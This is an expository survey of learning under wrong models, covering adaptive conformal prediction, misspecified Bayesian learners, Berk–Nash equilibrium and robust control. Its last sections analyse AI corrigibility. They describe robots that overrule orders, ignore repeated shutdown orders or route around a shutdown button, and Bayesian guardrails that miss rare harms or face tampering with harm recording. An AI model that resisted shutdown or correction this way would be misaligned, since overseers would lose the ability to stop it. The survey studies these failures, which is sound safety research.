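Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to set the width of its prediction intervals, without changing the model. Suppose a forecaster has made 99 predictions, and the 90th smallest error was 4 degrees. The next interval is then the new forecast plus or minus 4 degrees. If the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, the next error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 errors. The interval therefore contains the outcome with probability 90%, however bad the forecaster is.

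Exchangeability fails when conditions change, including how the model itself is run. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) shows this in eight small language models, where altering the numerical precision of the weights or the randomness of the output after calibration was enough to make the stated reliability substantially too high.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, added a feedback loop. Let α be the target miss rate, say 10%, and let err(t) be 1 if the interval at step t misses the outcome and 0 if it doesn't. The method builds each interval from past errors as if the target were α(t), and then adjusts α(t):

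α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises α(t) by 0.001. This update is integral control of the miss rate.

The guarantee follows from three observations:

1. If α(t) falls below zero, the method outputs an interval that contains everything. That can't miss, so α(t) rises. If α(t) goes above one, the interval is empty and always misses, so α(t) falls. Each step is smaller than γ, so α(t) stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
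2. Adding up the rule over T steps gives α(T+1) − α(1) = γ(αT − number of misses).
3. Dividing by γT shows that the average miss rate differs from α by at most

(max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ) / (γT)

With a target of 10%, α(1) = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the average after 10,000 steps is within 0.91 percentage points of the target. The proof makes no assumption about the data, so this holds even if an opponent chooses every outcome. After 1,000 steps, though, the bound is 9.1 points, and after 100 steps it is 91 points, which is too loose to be useful.

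A larger γ tightens the bound but makes the intervals more erratic. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) points out that the best γ depends on how much conditions will change, which nobody knows in advance. Gibbs and Candès later dealt with this by running several values of γ in parallel and combining the results.

### Tests on markets, elections and epidemics

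Gibbs and Candès first tried the method on stock market volatility, with a 90% coverage target and γ = 0.005. They forecast volatility with a standard financial model, refitted each day to the previous 1,250 trading days. With a fixed α, coverage strayed far from 90% on some stocks, notably Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. On all 12 stocks, the adaptive intervals' coverage over any two-year window varied no more than it would have if each interval had missed independently with a probability of 10%.

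The other test replayed the 2020 US presidential election in about 3,000 counties, predicting Joe Biden's votes in each as results arrived from east to west. Coverage with a fixed α dropped sharply when the count reached a new time zone, while adaptive coverage stayed near 90%. The theorem alone guarantees only that average coverage is within 6 points of the target after 3,000 counties. The designer's choices also affected coverage, which swung much more widely in the volatility test when Gibbs and Candès measured errors in absolute terms rather than relative to the predicted volatility.

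The intervals can also become uselessly wide. In the instrument example, wear tripled the standard deviation of the noise from 3 to 9. If the method keeps using the old errors, the largest of which was 10, no finite interval can extend more than 10 either side of the forecast, and even the widest finite interval misses 27% of the time. To bring the average miss rate down to 10%, more than six in every ten intervals must be infinite. Refreshing the stored errors, as Gibbs and Candès did, reduces this problem.

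Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, avoid infinite intervals by adjusting the half-width q directly:

q(t+1) = q(t) + η(err(t) − α)

If no error exceeds some bound b, the average miss rate is within (b + η)/(ηT) of the target, and the user doesn't need to know b. The full method adds a further integral term, which reacts more steeply as the accumulated discrepancy grows, and a second model that predicts the size of the next error. That model replaces the derivative term in a PID controller.

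When a neural network forecast half-hourly electricity demand in New South Wales, adaptive conformal inference achieved 89.9% coverage against a target of 90%, but at least a tenth of its intervals were infinite. The PID version achieved 90.1% coverage with finite intervals, averaging 0.174 wide on a scale where demand runs from 0 to 1. Most of the improvement came from the second model, which had the daily cycle built in, much as the heated room's controller needed an oscillator with the right period. If the errors have no predictable pattern, such a model only adds noise.

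The PID version also corrected four-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, with a target coverage of 80%. During ten weeks of the winter wave of 2020–21, the intervals from the combined forecast that the US public health agency used in its official communications contained the actual number of deaths in only two weeks. The corrected intervals contained it in seven, because the second model had learned from the same errors in other states. Over the whole two years, the corrected intervals were also 37% wider on average than the original ones.

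### Correcting averages in general

The same argument applies to quantities other than the miss rate. Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025), in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, consider any rule of the form θ(t+1) = θ(t) − ηg(t), where g(t) is the slope of the loss at step t. Adding up the steps shows that the average slope is

(θ(1) − θ(T+1)) / (ηT)

The average gradient goes to zero as long as the parameter θ grows more slowly than the number of steps T. This property is called gradient equilibrium. For squared error loss, it means the predictions are neither too high nor too low on average. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) connects this property to a much older theory of repeated games, in which a player tries to steer the average payoff into a chosen set whatever the opponent does.

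One of their tests used a reward model, which is trained to score a language model's answers as a person would. Adding a running correction to its helpfulness scores drove the average error towards zero. They also showed that Elo ratings, which rank language models by people's votes between pairs of answers, can give win-rate predictions that are right on average for each model.

A model can have zero average error even when every prediction is wrong. If the true value is always 0 and the predictions alternate between 10 and −10, the errors cancel, but each prediction is off by 10. A reward model could similarly overrate flattering answers and underrate blunt ones by the same amount. A separate correction for each type of answer would fix this, but only if the answers were labeled by type.

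None of these corrections repairs the underlying model. *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (2026) observes that most of the research adjusts the threshold and treats the forecasting model as given. The inspector with the worn tool would get a reliable average miss rate without learning that the tool was worn.

### When nobody checks the answers

The feedback rule needs to know whether each interval contained the outcome. Gibbs and Candès acknowledge that outcomes often arrive late or in large batches. If they arrive 50 steps late, the first 50 intervals after a sudden change get no correction for it.

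Users of a language model may rate an answer with a thumbs up or down without supplying the right one. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, use such ratings to decide when a model should reply "I don't know". The model answers only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, which the algorithm adjusts to limit the share of answers that are wrong. One rating gives information about many thresholds, because every threshold below the model's confidence would have produced the same answer. Over T questions, the excess over the permitted error rate shrinks roughly as 1/√T, even if an opponent picks questions in response to the model's earlier behaviour. A model that never answers also counts as meeting the limit.

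In other systems, the correct label is known only for the few inputs sent for checking. For example, a monitor that takes little compute might screen a language model's inputs for danger and pass a few to a person or a stronger model. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) shows that passing on a random sample is enough. If the system passes on one input in a hundred, each label it gets back is weighted by 100, which gives an unbiased estimate of how every possible threshold would have performed. For T inputs, the share needed is T^(−1/3), or 1% when T is a million, and the shortfall in expected coverage shrinks at the same rate. The proof assumes that the sequence of inputs is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover an attacker who adapts to the monitor's behaviour.

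### What an average permits

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls long-run coverage a weaker guarantee than the usual one, because it holds only on average over the stream. For example, the official COVID-19 forecast for California had 82% coverage over the whole period, slightly above its 80% target, even though it missed eight weeks out of ten at the height of a deadly wave. Without assumptions about the data, the only way to guarantee coverage at each step is to make every interval infinite.

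Intervals can meet the average coverage target exactly and still be useless. A forecaster that gives nine intervals containing every possible outcome and then one empty interval has 90% coverage. Capping the intervals to prevent this removes adaptive conformal inference's guarantee, so *When World Models Lie* (2026), which applies the method to safety analysis based on a possibly wrong model of the world, states the guarantee only for a version that allows infinite thresholds.

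The rule also responds only after a miss. A 10% target over 10,000 steps allows about 1,000 misses, and they may all fall on the cases where a miss does the most harm. The 2023 PID paper extends its bound from misses to any loss between 0 and 1, so a bad miss can count for more than a mild one. But a single failure, such as a valve that fails the first time anyone opens it, raises the average loss over 10,000 steps by only 0.01 percentage points, even if it is assigned the maximum loss of 1.

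## Learners whose actions shape the data they learn from

The inspectors' beliefs had no effect on the machine they were inspecting. A shop's estimate of demand, however, determines its prices, and those prices determine which sales figures it sees next. If its hypothesis class leaves out the true demand curve, the pseudo-true parameter (the best-fitting member of the class) can differ from one price to another. The shop may then set a price based on one estimate and get sales data that fit a different estimate better.

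### A bet that defeats itself

*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) includes an example that works as a betting game. In each round the learner bets on heads or tails, and a hidden mechanism makes the coin land against the bet three times in four. The learner assumes the coin's bias is the same whatever it bets, and starts with some probability on every possible bias.

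After a long run of bets on tails, about 75% of the tosses have been heads, so the learner switches to heads. Tails then becomes the more common result, the learner's estimate of the probability of heads falls below one half, and it switches back. The learner never stops switching, but Esponda and colleagues prove that the share of its bets on each side converges to one half. By then the learner expects to win half its bets but is winning only a quarter of them.

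If the learner considers only two biases, 0.4 and 0.6, its beliefs never settle either. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.6 by 1.5, and whenever the odds favour one bias, the learner's bets produce evidence for the other.

With three actions, even the frequencies can fail to settle. In another of their examples, data from the first action favour the second, data from the second favour the third, and data from the third favour the first, so the learner cycles through them forever. Each cycle takes longer than the last by a roughly constant factor, because the estimate averages over an ever longer history.

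### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe where such a learner can come to rest. A strategy, which may mix several actions, is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if there is a belief that meets two conditions:

1. Every action in the strategy is optimal given the belief.
2. The belief gives probability only to hypotheses that minimize the KL divergence from the truth, averaged over actions according to how often the strategy uses them.

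In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal given their beliefs, and those beliefs fit the data generated by the players' strategies as closely as the player's model allows. A Nash equilibrium has the same first condition but requires correct beliefs. Esponda and Pouzo prove that a Berk-Nash equilibrium always exists when there are finitely many actions and outcomes, and that if behaviour settles, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

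*Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* (Nyarko, 1991) showed that a monopolist with a wrong model of demand can keep changing its beliefs and prices forever. In Esponda and Pouzo's version, the monopolist has no costs and can charge 2 or 10. It sells an average of 34 units at the lower price and 2 at the higher one, for revenues of 68 and 20. The line through those points is 42 − 4 × price, but the monopolist considers only lines of the form a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5.

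While the monopolist charges 2, the best-fitting line for sales is 40 − 3 × price. This line predicts sales at that price exactly, but it also predicts revenue of 100 at a price of 10. The monopolist raises its price to 10 and sells 2 units. The lines that best fit those sales all predict revenue above 50 at a price of 2, so the monopolist returns to that price.

In the only equilibrium, the monopolist charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and estimates a slope of 10/3. At that slope, both prices have a predicted revenue of 66.7. The actual average revenue is also 66.7, which is 2% below the best possible, so endless switching costs this monopolist very little.

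A wrong model can even lead to the best action. Suppose tax rates rise with income, and a worker assumes that tax is a fixed share of income. The worker learns the average rate, which is lower than the rate on the last pound earned, and so works too much. Esponda and Pouzo show that a worker who instead assumes that tax is a constant plus a fixed share of income learns the right rate on the last pound and works the right amount, despite being wrong about the tax schedule as a whole.

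Some equilibria can never be long-run outcomes. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2020), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, consider hypotheses that tie for best fit. The posterior keeps moving between them, as it did for the learner with a fair coin, so the learner can settle on an action only if that action is optimal under all of them. If an action is strictly better than every alternative under all of them, there are starting beliefs from which the learner will almost certainly settle on it. Two learners with the same wrong hypothesis class but different priors can therefore end up acting differently.

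Caring more about the future gives a learner more reason to experiment, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner's beliefs will converge. *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, by Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, gives an example with three actions in which beliefs converge if the learner cares only about the next payoff, but not if the learner is sufficiently patient.

### An agent that overrates its ability

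Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, study a learner whose actions make its beliefs steadily worse. In a simple case of their model, average output is

ability + fundamental − 0.8 × |action − fundamental|

The fundamental is some fact about the world that the agent has to match, such as how much work its teammates can handle alone. Ability and the fundamental are both actually 0, so the best action is 0. The agent is certain that its ability is 1 and learns only about the fundamental. Suppose that it keeps each action long enough for average output to become clear:

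1. It starts with the right estimate of the fundamental, chooses 0 and expects an output of 1. The average is 0. With ability fixed at 1, only a fundamental of −0.56 explains this.
2. It therefore chooses −0.56, which lowers output to −0.44. The estimate that explains this is −1.05.
3. It chooses −1.05, output falls again, and so on. Each round covers a ninth of the remaining distance to −5.

At −5 the agent expects an output of 1 − 5 = −4 and gets it. Overrating its ability by 1 has reduced its output by 4 units. If it had kept its action at 0 throughout, its estimate would have stopped at −0.56 and it would have lost no output.

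Heidhues and colleagues prove that an agent that updates after every observation also converges to its limiting belief, provided the loss from a wrong action is smooth and meets some other conditions. They also show that the agent ends up further from the truth when wrong actions cause larger losses. With a loss of 0.5 per unit of distance, the limiting belief is −2, and with 0.9 it is −10. They compare this to a manager who responds to a disappointing employee with closer control and duller work, which further lowers the employee's motivation and performance.

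The final error is large because each revision closes little of the gap between expected and actual output. The gap starts at 1. When the agent lowers its estimate of the fundamental by one unit, expected output falls by 1, but the agent also changes its action, which lowers actual output by 0.8. The gap shrinks by only 0.2, so the estimate must fall by five units to close it.

Unlike a thermostat, which moves the temperature towards its target, this agent moves output away from what it first expected. The gap between expected and actual output closes only because the expectation falls faster than the output. The agent is revising its belief about the wrong quantity. If it had instead lowered its estimate of its own ability by 1, the gap would have closed immediately and the action would have stayed at 0.

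A feedback rule that tries small changes to the action and keeps those that raise average output would also reach 0, without estimating ability. But here too, feedback has to push in the right direction. A controller that aimed for an output of 1 and lowered its action whenever output fell short would keep lowering it forever, because no action achieves that target.

Once the agent has settled, checking its predictions doesn't reveal its mistake. Heidhues and colleagues prove that the noise it infers from its results has exactly the distribution it expects. A different action would reveal the mistake. If the agent moved from −5 to −4, it would expect output to fall by 0.8 but would see it rise by 0.8. Because it expects output to fall, it has no reason to try. In the laboratory study *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, letting biased people experiment and gather new information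 didn't help, and sometimes made matters worse.

An agent that underrates its ability by 1 does much better. It overrates the fundamental, but its wrong action then lowers output, which is evidence against the optimistic estimate. Each unit of revision closes 1.8 units of the gap, so the estimate settles at 0.56 and the agent loses only 0.44 units of output. Overconfidence is harmless if output depends only on the action and the sum of ability and the fundamental. The agent then underrates the fundamental by as much as it overrates itself, so it gets the sum right and chooses the best action.

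### Planning for a distorted model

A learner that knows its models may all be wrong could choose its actions more cautiously. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted robust control to economic models for this purpose. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, describes their rule, which starts from one model q and gives each action the value

min over p of [E_p(payoff) + KL(p‖q) / λ]

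An imaginary opponent replaces q with the distribution p that is worst for the action, subject to a penalty for moving away from q. The decision-maker picks the action with the highest resulting value. As λ approaches zero, the penalty becomes so large that the opponent stays at q, and the rule reduces to maximizing expected payoff under q. A larger λ makes the decision-maker more cautious. If payoffs are normally distributed under q, the rule subtracts λ/2 times the variance from the mean.

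In Lanzani's simplest example, a learner can bet on heads, bet on tails or sit out. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong one costs 1, and sitting out pays nothing. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the learner considers only two models, one with a 90% chance of heads and one with 40%. The 40% model fits better, so an ordinary Bayesian ends up betting on tails, expecting to gain 0.2 per toss but losing 0.2 on average. Under Hansen and Sargent's rule, with the 40% model as q, the bet on tails loses value as λ rises, and the learner sits out once λ is above 0.41.

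The formula guarantees that if the true distribution is p, the chosen action's expected payoff is at least its calculated value minus KL(p‖q)/λ. Like a stability margin, this bound limits the harm that a given amount of model error can do. But it offers no protection against a possible event that q rules out, because the divergence is then infinite. If q assigns zero probability to a valve failing, no value of λ makes the decision-maker careful about opening it.

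The drawback is that someone has to choose λ in advance. If the coin did land heads 40% of the time, a learner with λ = 0.5 would still never bet, giving up an average of 0.2 per toss. With λ = 0.1, it would bet on tails whether the model was right or wrong.

### Caution that depends on how well the models fit

Lanzani's own rule sets λ from the data. The learner updates its beliefs in the usual way, calculates Hansen and Sargent's value for each action under each model, and averages these values using its posterior. After t observations, it sets

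λ = LLR / (c × t)

LLR is the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the best distribution from a much wider set fits the history than the best of the learner's own models does. The constant c determines how much misfit the learner tolerates.

In the coin example, LLR/t approaches 0.081 nats, the KL divergence of the 40% model from the truth. With c = 0.1, λ approaches 0.81 and the learner sits out. If its models had included the true 60%, LLR/t would have approached zero, and the learner would have ended up betting on heads.

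Lanzani proves that, for a suitable c, the rule has two properties:

- However wrong the models are, the long-run average payoff is at most slightly below what the learner could secure whatever happened.
- If one of the models is right or nearly right, the average payoff is close to that of the best action.

Ordinary Bayesian choice lacks the first property, and always planning for the worst case lacks the second. It also matters how strongly the learner's caution responds to misfit. If the response is too weak, behaviour can settle only at a Berk–Nash equilibrium, as if the learner had no doubts about its models. If the response is too strong, for example because the learner divides LLR by √t instead of t, and the models are wrong, the learner can settle only on the action that is best in the worst case those models allow.

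These guarantees are modest. The cautious bettor earns nothing per toss, while a bet on heads would earn 0.2. The right c depends on the problem, and the proof holds only if the same model fits best whatever the learner does.

Caution can also reduce the bias from a wrong model. The worker who confuses average and marginal tax rates works less when cautious, which is a move in the right direction. Lanzani cites a study by Rees-Jones and Taubinsky in which about 40% of people held beliefs that matched this simplification, but 20% fewer acted on them. Caution doesn't always help, though. A buyer who doesn't realize that sellers ask more for better goods bids too low, and caution makes staying out of the market even more attractive.

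The rule does not always produce steady behaviour either. Lanzani describes a central bank whose model omits the fact that aggressive policy makes inflation more variable. The model fits well under cautious policy, so the bank's concern about misspecification fades and its policy becomes aggressive. The model then fits badly, the bank's concern rises, and it returns to cautious policy.

The rule doesn't help the agent that overrates its ability. If the noise in output follows the same bell curve for every action, caution lowers the value of all actions equally, and the agent chooses as before. Its model also fits perfectly at −5, so it has no reason to doubt the model.

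### Hypotheses that are sets of distributions

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, changes what counts as a hypothesis. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected payoff under the worst distribution in the set:

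max over policies of [min over p in the set of E_p(payoff)]

With several such hypotheses, the agent also has a prior over the sets and learns which of them fit.

Suppose the bettor has one hypothesis that the chance of heads is always between 55% and 95%, and another that it is always between 20% and 50%. The true chance, 60%, lies in the first range, and enough tosses will rule out the second. The bettor then bets on heads, expecting to earn at least 0.1 per toss under the first hypothesis, and earns 0.2 on average. The minimum of 0.1 still holds if the chance of heads drifts within the first range, or if an opponent changes it within that range in response to the bets.

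More generally, if the true environment belongs to one of the sets and the agent can learn which one, its long-run payoff is at least roughly the best worst-case payoff for that set. The agent doesn't need an exact model of the environment, which is useful when the environment is larger than the agent or contains other agents that predict it. But if none of the sets contains the true environment, the agent can be misled, just as a Bayesian can be misled by a wrong distribution.

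As in robust control, a wide set makes the learner cautious. If the range were 45% to 95%, a bet on heads could lose 0.1 per toss on average, so the learner would decline the bet and give up the 0.2. Computation is also harder than in ordinary Bayesian planning, because the learner has to search for the worst case as well as the best policy. To keep its later choices consistent with its original plan, it must also track payoffs in situations that could have arisen but didn't.

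### Minimizing worst-case regret

Regret is the difference between what a strategy achieves and what someone who knew the truth could have achieved. If the chance of heads can be anywhere from 45% to 95%, sitting out has a regret of 0.9 when the chance is 95%, while betting on heads has a regret of at most 0.2. A learner that picks whichever of the three options has the lowest worst-case regret would therefore bet on heads.

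Carruth, Eggl and colleagues (2024), in *Almost Optimal Agnostic Control of Unknown Linear Dynamics*, apply this standard to a controller that has no prior. The controlled quantity q changes according to

dq/dt = aq + u + noise

where u is the control and a is unknown. If a is positive, q runs away unless the controller acts. The cost is the total of q² + u² over a fixed period, and the aim is to minimize the largest regret over all possible values of a. Carruth and colleagues measure regret either as a difference in expected cost or as a ratio. They have emergencies in mind, such as landing an aircraft that has just lost a wing, where good performance in the long run is no use.

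When the parameter a lies in a known range, the best strategy is Bayesian. The controller acts as if a could take only a few values, each with a set probability, although there is no reason to think this is true. The designer chooses those values and probabilities so that the strategy has the same regret at each value and no higher regret anywhere else in the range.

No other strategy can therefore have a lower worst-case regret. A rival with a lower cost at every chosen value would also have a lower expected cost under the artificial prior, which is impossible because the strategy is optimal for that prior. So at one or more of those values, the rival's regret is at least as high as the strategy's worst.

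If a can be any real number, Carruth and colleagues construct strategies whose worst-case regret is as close as one likes to the minimum, with regret measured by a version of the ratio that ignores negligible costs. Both results assume, with support from simulations but no proof, that a certain equation has a well-behaved solution. Finding the strategy requires solving that equation in four variables: the position, the time and two running totals that summarize the evidence about a. The results cover only one controlled quantity with one unknown number, and the controller still assumes that the linear equation and the type of noise are correct.

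The setup also assumes that the direction in which the control u moves q is known. Carruth and colleagues discuss a system without this assumption, in which u is equally likely to move q in either direction. They conjecture that this system has no optimal strategy, because applying a stronger control at the right moment would always reveal the direction sooner.

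## AI systems that infer preferences or harm from a wrong model

The learners discussed so far have known what counts as a good outcome. An AI system that works for people may have to infer that too, from their orders or from data about which actions cause harm. If its hypothesis class leaves out what people care about, it can treat a person's correction as the person's mistake.

### The off-switch argument

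Suppose a robot is considering an action that its user would value at either +10 or −10, and it assigns a 70% probability to +10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. The robot could instead announce the action and give the user a chance to switch the robot off. A user who always judges correctly would allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, which makes waiting worth 7 on average. A robot whose only goal is to achieve what its user values therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone, even if nobody programmed it to obey.

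*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) argues that a robot can do better by waiting for its user's decision than by acting on its own. According to *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), this depends on the user's instructions being informative about which actions are valuable, and on the robot being unsure enough to need them. In a simple example, waiting is better as long as the user is less likely to be wrong than the robot. A robot that is 70% confident should defer to a user who errs in up to 30% of cases, but one that is 99% confident should defer only to a user who errs in fewer than 1%.

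Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, makes a similar distinction. An agent that is uncertain of its goal prefers to accept a human veto if its uncertainty is well calibrated and the humans are rational enough. An agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in correction has an incentive to make a veto less likely, whatever its goal. Under misspecification, ordinary updating can turn the first kind of agent into the second. A robot as confident in its judgment as the two inspectors became in a false defect rate would overrule anyone who errs more than once in a million decisions.

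### Robots that leave out what people care about

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) is an early analysis of how the argument fails. In each round of its simulations, a person orders one of 10 actions and a robot decides whether to obey. Each action has 10 features, and its value to the person is a weighted sum of them. The robot knows the features but not the weights. The person is "noisily rational", meaning they are more likely to order better actions but sometimes make mistakes. They are about 2.7 times as likely to order one action as another worth two units less. The robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far, then takes the action that scores highest on its estimate.

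If its model is right, a robot that uses the posterior average of the person's preference weights does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and it does better unless the person is perfectly rational. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

Milli and colleagues then removed some features from the robot's model. The robot obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. For example, suppose someone values speed and quiet, but the robot's model contains only speed. When she orders it to take the slow, quiet route past a sleeping baby, the order can only be a mistake under its model, so the robot takes the fast route.

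Such a robot cannot follow some orders. If its model has a single feature, the action it ranks best always has either the most or the least of that feature, depending on the sign of the weight. The robot therefore never chooses any of the eight actions in between, even if one of them is shutting down and the person orders it repeatedly.

Adding irrelevant features to the robot's model had the opposite effect. The robot obeyed more than it would have with the right model, because with more weights to adjust, some setting of them makes almost any order look reasonable. It still did better than blind obedience and eventually did as well as possible, since the larger model can still represent the true weights. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of a model that is too complex.

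They also looked at robots that misjudge how rational the person is. A robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate of the weights isn't affected. If it thinks the person is twice as noisy as she is, all its estimated weights double, which leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. The Bayes-optimal robot, which uses the posterior average, can rank them wrongly. Its prior fixes the likely size of the weights, so if it overestimates the noise, it relies too little on the orders and too much on the prior. The policy that is best under a correct model is therefore less robust to this error than a cruder one, as with the optimal controllers in Doyle's example.

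Maximum likelihood doesn't help if people err in a consistent direction. Suppose someone orders cake over fruit 80% of the time and always regrets it. A robot that assumes noisy rationality, with the same noise level as in the simulations, infers that cake is worth about 2.8 units more to her than fruit. More orders increase its confidence, and it brings cake even when she orders fruit. Assuming a different noise level changes the size of the estimate but not its sign. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people aren't truly noisily rational, and mention work by Evans and others that models people who are inconsistent over time or have false beliefs.

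### A test for missing features

Milli and colleagues propose a way for the robot to detect that its model is too small. It relies on the fact that a maximum-likelihood robot follows a person's first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice.

1. The robot obeys every one of the first ten orders.
2. For each order, it fits the weights to that order alone and checks whether they would have led it to the same action.
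3. If the share of matches is close to one, it starts acting on its own estimate. If not, it concludes that features are missing and obeys from then on.

In the simulations, a robot with this test outperformed one without it when features were missing and matched it when none were. The fallback resembles a feedback controller because the robot stops trying to explain the orders and just responds to them.

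But the test detects only large omissions. If ten actions have random feature values, then for each action, some weighting of just nine features makes it the best of the ten. A robot that is missing one feature out of ten will therefore pass practically every time, even if that feature is the one the person cares about most.

Carey describes another error that the test can't catch. Suppose the robot's software treats two different actions as the same one, and the robot performs the worse of the two whenever it chooses that action. The person keeps ordering the better one. These orders fit the robot's model perfectly, so the robot passes the test and then performs the worse action forever. If the better action was shutting down, the robot ignores every later order to shut down.

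### One sign error

Carey's main example shows how the off-switch argument can fail when a robot is uncertain about the wrong thing. The robot can choose a safe option, worth 1 to the person, or a risky one, equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value the risky option has. On the way to the risky option, the robot passes through a state in which the person can order it to shut down, which is worth 0.

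In 90% of cases, the robot has the right formula for the value of the risky option, 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1. In the other 10%, a programmer typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ, but its formula gives the risky option a value of either 2 or 54. Both are better than the safe option or shutting down, so nothing the person can tell the robot about θ will make it choose either of those instead.

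The risky option is actually worth −50 in half of these faulty cases, or 5% of all cases, which contributes −2.5 to the average. The remaining cases are worth at most 2 each, so the person loses at least 0.6 on average, whatever orders she gives. The theorems supporting deference don't apply, because they assume the robot's posterior is correct for the situation.

Programming the robot to obey every shutdown order without evaluating it first fixes the problem in this example. The person orders the safe option, and if the robot heads for the risky one anyway, she shuts it down. This is worth 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot has a route to the risky option that avoids the shutdown state, it takes it.

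Carey tries two ways of rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward makes it shut down even when it is working properly. If it instead gets exactly the reward it expected from continuing, it accepts shutdown as long as avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off. If avoiding the button would leave it slightly better off, perhaps because it can use the button's parts for something else, it avoids the button. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that overrides the rest of the system and that the system has no incentive to remove.

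### Blocking an action if any plausible theory predicts harm

A guardrail is a separate check that can block an agent's action before it happens. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask whether Bayesian inference could provide a guardrail that comes with a guarantee. They imagine a committee of wise people, each with a different theory of the world that fits the data equally well. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes on whether an action is dangerous, the others can outvote the member who is right. If it uses the highest prediction of harm from any member, it can't underestimate the risk.

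With unequal theories, the committee needs a rule for who gets a seat. The guardrail ranks theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is then

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept

This holds for every action at every time, with probability at least 1 − δ, if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. The proof has three steps:

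1. If the true theory generates the data, the expected value of one divided by its posterior probability never increases.
2. The chance that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is therefore at most δ.
3. Posterior probabilities add up to at most one, so the guardrail always keeps a theory whose posterior is above α.

The observations don't have to be independent, but the true theory must have a positive prior probability. If that probability is 1% and δ is 5%, α has to be below 0.0005.

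For independent observations, Bengio and colleagues give a simpler rule. It multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm that theory predicts, then uses the prediction of the theory with the highest product. With enough data, this prediction is at least as high as the true probability of harm, but the theorem gives no bound on how much data is needed.

The bound also offers some protection against tampering. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the system records harm. Their predictions agree as long as the recording works, so a guardrail with a small enough α keeps both theories and can block an action that would disable the recording, even if the recording has never been disabled before.

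### The bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested several guardrails on a gambling machine with 10 arms that explodes if it pays out too much. Each arm has 10 features, each present or absent, and its average payout is the number of features that match a hidden list. The agent starts with equal probabilities on all 1,024 possible lists and prefers arms it expects to pay well. An episode lasts up to 25 steps, but ends early if the machine explodes or the guardrail rejects every arm. The team ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

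With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. In between, it did slightly better or slightly worse than a guardrail that averaged the harm predictions of all the theories, weighted by posterior probability. Since each list has a prior probability of 1/1,024, a 95% guarantee needs an α below about 0.00005, which is at the cautious end of the range.

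Even a guardrail given the true list often failed if it allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of an explosion. Twenty-five actions that each carry a 10% risk together carry a 93% chance of at least one explosion. The experiment did not test misspecification, because the true list was always among the 1,024.

### When the true theory is missing

Bengio and colleagues point out that their convergence result for independent data can be adapted to cases where the truth lies outside the class, with convergence to the theories closest to the truth in KL divergence instead. This doesn't restore the bound on harm, because a theory can be the closest overall and still be badly wrong about the one situation that matters.

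Suppose two false theories have equal prior probabilities. Theory A predicts everyday data better than theory B by 0.01 nats per observation. One observation in 1,000 comes from a rare context in which an action causes harm half the time. Theory B gives the correct probability of harm in this context, but theory A gives 1%. Each observation of the rare context favours B by an average of 1.61 nats.

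After 10,000 observations, A has gained about 100 nats from everyday data and lost about 16 from the ten rare cases. It leads by 84 nats, or odds of more than 10³⁶ to one. The rule that multiplies harm by posterior probability selects A and gives a 1% chance of harm, when the true chance is 50%. Replacing the truth with the closest theory gives a valid bound, but only on the harm that theory A predicts.

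The committee rule fails too. With α at 0.0005, the guardrail drops theory B after about 900 observations on average, and by then the rare context has typically appeared about once. More data of the same kind makes the problem worse, because A's lead keeps growing. B would win only if the dangerous context made up more than about one observation in 160.

Suppose the guardrail then lets an agent take the action repeatedly. About 52 more observations of the rare context would be needed to erase B's deficit of 84 nats, and about 26 of these would involve harm.

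### Scientist AI and the case for Bayesian caution

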